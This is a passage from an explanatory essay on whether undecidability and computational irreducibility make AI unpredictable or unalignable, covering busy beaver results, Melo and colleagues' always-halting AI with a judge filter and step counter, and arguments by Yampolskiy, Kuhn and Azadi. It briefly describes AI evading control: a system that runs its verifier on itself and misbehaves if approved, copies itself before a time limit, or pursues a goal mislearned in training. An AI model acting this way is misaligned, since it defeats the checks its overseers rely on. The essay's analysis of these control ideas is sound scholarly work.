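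Both theorems also assume unlimited time and memory. A real computer has limited memory, so a larger computer could in principle determine whether any program on it will stop, as with a finite board in the Game of Life. But a version of the Contrary argument still works within a time limit. Suppose a predictor needed only half a million steps to tell whether any program would stop within a million. A contrary program could run the predictor and still have nearly half a million steps left in which to do the opposite. So a predictor that is right about every program must sometimes do about as much work as the program itself.

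Researchers still use undecidability to draw conclusions about AI in general. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão et al., 2026) claims to prove mathematically that misalignment, in which an AI acts against human values, is inevitable. It argues from the halting problem that nobody can fully control sufficiently general systems, and proposes letting different AI agents keep one another in check. But a particular system can be aligned even if no method can check every system. The paper's experiments measured how easily language models changed their opinions while debating ten ethical topics, which has no bearing on the proof.

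### The busy beaver problem

Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the busy beaver problem, on which mathematicians have since made a great deal of progress. It concerns Turing machines, which are very simple imaginary computers. A Turing machine moves along an endless tape of cells, each containing 0 or 1, and is always in one of a few states. Its state and the symbol in the current cell determine what it writes, which way it moves and which state comes next. This machine has two states, A and B:

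| State | If the cell contains 0 | If the cell contains 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Write 1, move right, change to B | Write 1, move left, change to B |
| B | Write 1, move left, change to A | Write 1, move right, stop |

Starting in state A on a tape of zeros, it stops after six steps and leaves four 1s. Some other two-state machines run for ever, but none that stops takes longer. The busy beaver value $S(n)$ is the largest number of steps any $n$-state machine takes before stopping when it starts on a tape of zeros, so $S(2) = 6$.

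The mathematician Tibor Radó introduced the problem in 1962 as a simple example of something no program can compute. Anyone who knew $S(n)$ could run any $n$-state machine for that many steps, and if it was still running, they would know it would never stop. A program that computed $S(n)$ for every $n$ would therefore solve the halting problem for machines that start on a blank tape, which is also undecidable.

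Some single values can be proved, and experts have been too pessimistic about them. In 1963 Radó called the four-state case "entirely hopeless at present". Twenty years later, Allen Brady published a proof that $S(4) = 107$. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that stops after 47,176,870 steps, and in 1990 Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove this was the record. In 2021 Alfonseca and colleagues still listed about 40 five-state machines as unsettled. An online group called bbchallenge, most of whose contributors had no university post, completed the proof in 2024. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes the proof.

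A five-state machine has ten entries in its table, each with 21 possibilities, so there are $21^{10}$ machines, or nearly 17 trillion. Leaving out those that differ only in unimportant ways reduced the number to 181,385,789. The group could show that a machine stops by running it, but had to prove that each of the others never does.

To prove that a machine never stops, most of its methods look for a set of situations that includes the starting one, that no step can lead out of, and in which the machine never stops. Suppose that whenever a machine in state A reads a 0, it moves right and stays in state A. If it is in state A, reading a 0, and there are only 0s to its right, the same will be true after every later step, so it will never stop. This proof doesn't require running the machine any further, and it resembles coarse-graining in that it ignores whatever the machine has already written.

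Such methods settled all but 13 of the machines, each of which needed its own proof. One of them behaves irregularly for more than $5 \times 10^{51}$ steps before it starts to repeat, so ordinary simulation could not have settled it. Another counts in a number system based on the Fibonacci sequence. A proof assistant, a program that verifies every step of a proof, checked the entire result.

#### What remains unsolved at six states

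Even among six-state machines that stop, some run for far too many steps to simulate one by one. The current record holder runs for more than $2\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow 5$ steps, a tower of twos whose height is itself the value of a tower of 65,536 twos.

A harder obstacle is a machine called Antihydra, whose fate depends on a short recursive sequence. The sequence starts at 8, and each later term is one and a half times the previous one, rounded down:

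$$8,\ 12,\ 18,\ 27,\ 40,\ 60,\ 90,\ 135,\ \ldots$$

Antihydra stops if it has ever produced more than twice as many odd terms as even ones. If odd and even terms are about equally common in the long run, this becomes less and less likely, so the machine probably runs for ever. As with Hofstadter's Q-sequence, this is a statistical argument about a deterministic rule, and nobody has a proof. bbchallenge's *BB(6)* (2026) compares the question to the Collatz problem, unsolved since the 1930s. In January 2026 an informal list contained 1,314 undecided six-state machines, counting equivalent ones once. bbchallenge's monthly newsletter, *TMBR* (2026), reports that the number fell sharply in February.

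Larger machines can encode famous problems. Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Researchers have built a 25-state machine that tests the even numbers in turn and stops only if it finds an exception, so proving the value of $S(25)$ would be at least as hard as settling the conjecture. A 748-state machine searches for a contradiction in a standard set of axioms for mathematics. If those axioms are consistent, nobody can use them to prove the value of $S(748)$.

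CSER's distinction between arbitrary and particular programs therefore has a limit, because the behaviour of some particular programs can't be determined by any present method, and that of a few can't be determined from the usual axioms. But people either built these programs to be hard or found them by searching through enormous numbers of candidates. Alfonseca and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that a superintelligent program would be harder to check, since it would have far more states than any known busy beaver. Akman makes the same inference, but some spaceships in the Game of Life are huge and still predictable, which counts against it.

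### AI that always halts

If the trouble comes from programs that may never stop, developers could build only AI systems that always stop, as *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes. The paper first applies the Contrary argument to a verifier that certifies AI systems as aligned. Somebody could build an AI that runs the verifier on its own code and misbehaves if the verifier approves it. Melo and colleagues conclude that developers should construct AI systems from parts with proven properties instead of trying to check arbitrary systems after building them.

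A simple neural network always halts, because it carries out a fixed number of additions and multiplications. If its input has $L$ bits, a checker could in principle try all $2^L$ possible inputs. A 300-bit input, which is fewer than 40 letters, has about $2 \times 10^{90}$ possible values, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest filtering the outputs with a program called the judge, which examines each one and replaces any it rejects with a standard harmless reply. The filtered system's outputs always pass this check, however complicated the network is.

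An AI agent can break this guarantee because it works in a loop and may never produce a final output for the judge to examine. Melo and colleagues would use a step counter that eventually forces the agent into a final state, or a goal that includes a growing penalty for time:

$$U(t, s) = R(s) - \alpha e^{\beta t}$$

Here $R(s)$ is the reward for reaching state $s$, $t$ is the running time, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the size and growth of the penalty. With $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.01$ per step and rewards capped at 100, the penalty is larger than any possible reward from step 461 onwards.

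The counter is much more reliable than the penalty because it is outside the agent and stops the agent no matter what it is computing. The penalty works only if the agent pursues the goal its developers gave it, and Melo and colleagues wrote their paper because a trained AI might not.

Ensuring that a system always halts is also not enough to make its other properties decidable, although they write that it is. It is enough if there is also a fixed limit on the length of the system's inputs or on its running time. For example, a program that takes an even number and checks whether it is the sum of two primes always halts, but knowing whether it will ever answer "no" for a number above 2 would settle Goldbach's conjecture.

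A system that halts may do harm first. It could send a damaging message in its first second, or copy itself to another computer before its time runs out. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that halting does not guarantee alignment, and that a decidable question may still take too long to answer. They also leave open how to write the judge, which would have to recognise harmful outputs. Language models already halt in normal use, because the surrounding software cuts off their answers after a set number of tokens. This has not made them easy to predict, so undecidability is probably not the main difficulty.

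### Predicting a more intelligent system

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has an argument that does not depend on the halting problem. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) argues that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of a system more intelligent than people, even if they know its final goals. His proof is by contradiction. Suppose a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. That person could then make the same decisions, and so would be as intelligent as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so nobody can predict its decisions.

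The weak step in Yampolskiy's proof is the inference that anyone who can predict a system's decisions must be as intelligent as the system. A person with a pencil can predict what a calculator will show, although the calculator is far faster. Someone who runs a copy of a chess program can predict its moves without knowing how to play. Both forecasters have extra time or a tool, and the proof excludes neither. It also treats prediction as all or nothing, but a beginner can predict a grandmaster's move when only one is legal. The argument makes it plausible that a person without extra time or tools could not foresee all the decisions in which the system's greater intelligence matters. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical forecasts can still do better than chance.

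Chess also shows that people can predict an outcome without predicting the actions that lead to it. The developers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did not know which moves it would choose, but they knew it would try to win. Elo ratings, which measure the strength of chess players, put a figure on such forecasts. A player rated $d$ points above an opponent has an expected score per game of

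$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. With a lead of 400 points, the expected score is 0.91, and with 800 points it is 0.99. As the stronger player improves, a weaker spectator will find the moves harder to guess and the result easier to predict. Writers on AI call this combination Vingean uncertainty, after the novelist Vernor Vinge.

The spectator can do this because everybody knows that a chess program's goal is to win. With advanced AI, the goal may be what people most need to predict. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that developers do not write goals directly into modern systems but shape them through training. They imagine a robot that is trained to find a red square in a maze but may have learned to seek the colour red instead. Both goals would produce the same behaviour until the robot had access to paint, when it might start painting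 the floor red.

Even someone who knew the system's goal could not predict how the system would pursue it. Yampolskiy notes that most of the many ways to reach any goal have undesirable side effects, and he concludes that completely safe AI will always be impossible. This conclusion is too strong, because people can sometimes be sure that a system will not do something without knowing what it will do. The software that runs a computer chess match rejects illegal moves, so a spectator can be certain that even the strongest program will never move a rook diagonally. But for AI in the wider world, nobody has an equally complete list of forbidden actions or a way to enforce it.

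Yampolskiy quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who expects that people could foresee some large-scale results of superintelligence. Bostrom thinks it would probably spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If there were several competing systems, people might be able to use economics to predict parts of their behaviour. And since people will create the first superintelligence, they may be able to influence its values. A forecaster could then list the values its creators are likely to have, and expect the world to settle into a state that satisfies one of those values as fully as possible. Yampolskiy also quotes Michael Nielsen, who adds that the laws of physics exclude some futures.

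These replies show that outcomes can be predictable even when actions are not, but some replies are stronger than others. The physical limits are the best supported, because they hold however intelligent the system is. Bostrom's forecast from values depends on the system adopting its creators' values, which the robot in the maze gives us reason to doubt. His forecast about space might be right whatever the system's values are, but people could not use it to predict whether they would survive.

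Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make an argument that resembles the halting proof. They start from the intuition that no intelligent system can know for certain what it will decide before it has weighed the reasons. If a simple procedure could predict whether a system was safe, a sufficiently intelligent system could run it on itself and learn its decision in advance, so they conclude that no such procedure exists. But a system can know some of its future behaviour for certain, as a chess program could if it contained a proof that it never makes illegal moves. The halting proof gets its contradiction from a program built to do the opposite of what is predicted, and most systems are not built that way. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also concede that their argument does not rule out predicting behaviour with high probability. For example, a person can be fairly confident, without thinking it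 over, that they won't have ice cream for dinner.

### Irreducibility and autonomy

Wolfram's claim that no AI can systematically "jump ahead" of a complex system is mainly about AI as a forecaster. As a test, he trained a neural network with about 800,000 weights on 32 million examples of one cellular automaton's behaviour. The network had to predict the second half of each pattern from the first. It was mostly right where the behaviour was simple, but only roughly right where it was complicated, and small errors made later predictions worse. This result is consistent with irreducibility but does not prove it. Wolfram also noticed sudden improvements during training and could not rule out more.

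To conclude that people cannot predict AI, one must also assume that the AI's own behaviour is irreducible. Even then, a laboratory could run a copy to predict it. Irreducibility would matter more if the forecast were needed sooner than a copy could produce it.

Current language models do not seem to be irreducible in every respect. Engineers often speed up a large model by using a much smaller one to predict the next few tokens, which the large model then checks all at once. This saves time only because many of the predictions are right. The small model is therefore a shortcut to the large model's output for easy parts of a text, but it may not be one for the hard parts.

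Azadi (2025), in *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, tries to derive unpredictability from autonomy. Azadi calls an agent autonomous if it has internal states that do not depend only on its immediate inputs, generates some of its actions from those states, and can read and change its surroundings. He argues that such an agent can simulate a universal computer by using its surroundings as the tape. Some questions about its future are then undecidable, because the halting problem is undecidable.

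His three conditions do not support this. Consider a machine that moves one cell to the right at every step, writing a 1 on odd steps and reversing the symbol it reads on even steps. It keeps track of whether the step is odd or even, acts partly on that basis, and reads and changes its surroundings, so it meets all three conditions. Yet anyone who knows the starting tape can predict where the machine will be after a million steps and what it will have written. Azadi's proof shows only that somebody could build a universal agent that meets the conditions.

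Azadi extends this result to all autonomous agents by assuming that an agent can achieve arbitrary goals. The extension depends almost entirely on this assumption, because one possible goal is to carry out whatever computation a universal computer would. No real system can achieve every goal or has unlimited memory, and Azadi acknowledges that his framework often assumes unlimited resources.

His definition of irreducibility has a more basic fault. It counts a process as irreducible only if the shortest program that produces the result from the input is about as long as the number of steps the process takes. But the process's own program already produces the result, and it does not get longer as the process runs. A program that runs Rule 30 for a million steps from one black cell needs eight bits for the rule, about 20 for the number of steps, and a short fixed part that applies the rule.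 No sufficiently long deterministic computation would be irreducible by this definition, including Azadi's own examples.

Azadi also denies that AI systems can have genuine autonomy, so his theorem would not apply to them even if it were sound. He recommends external controls and rigorous verification for AI.
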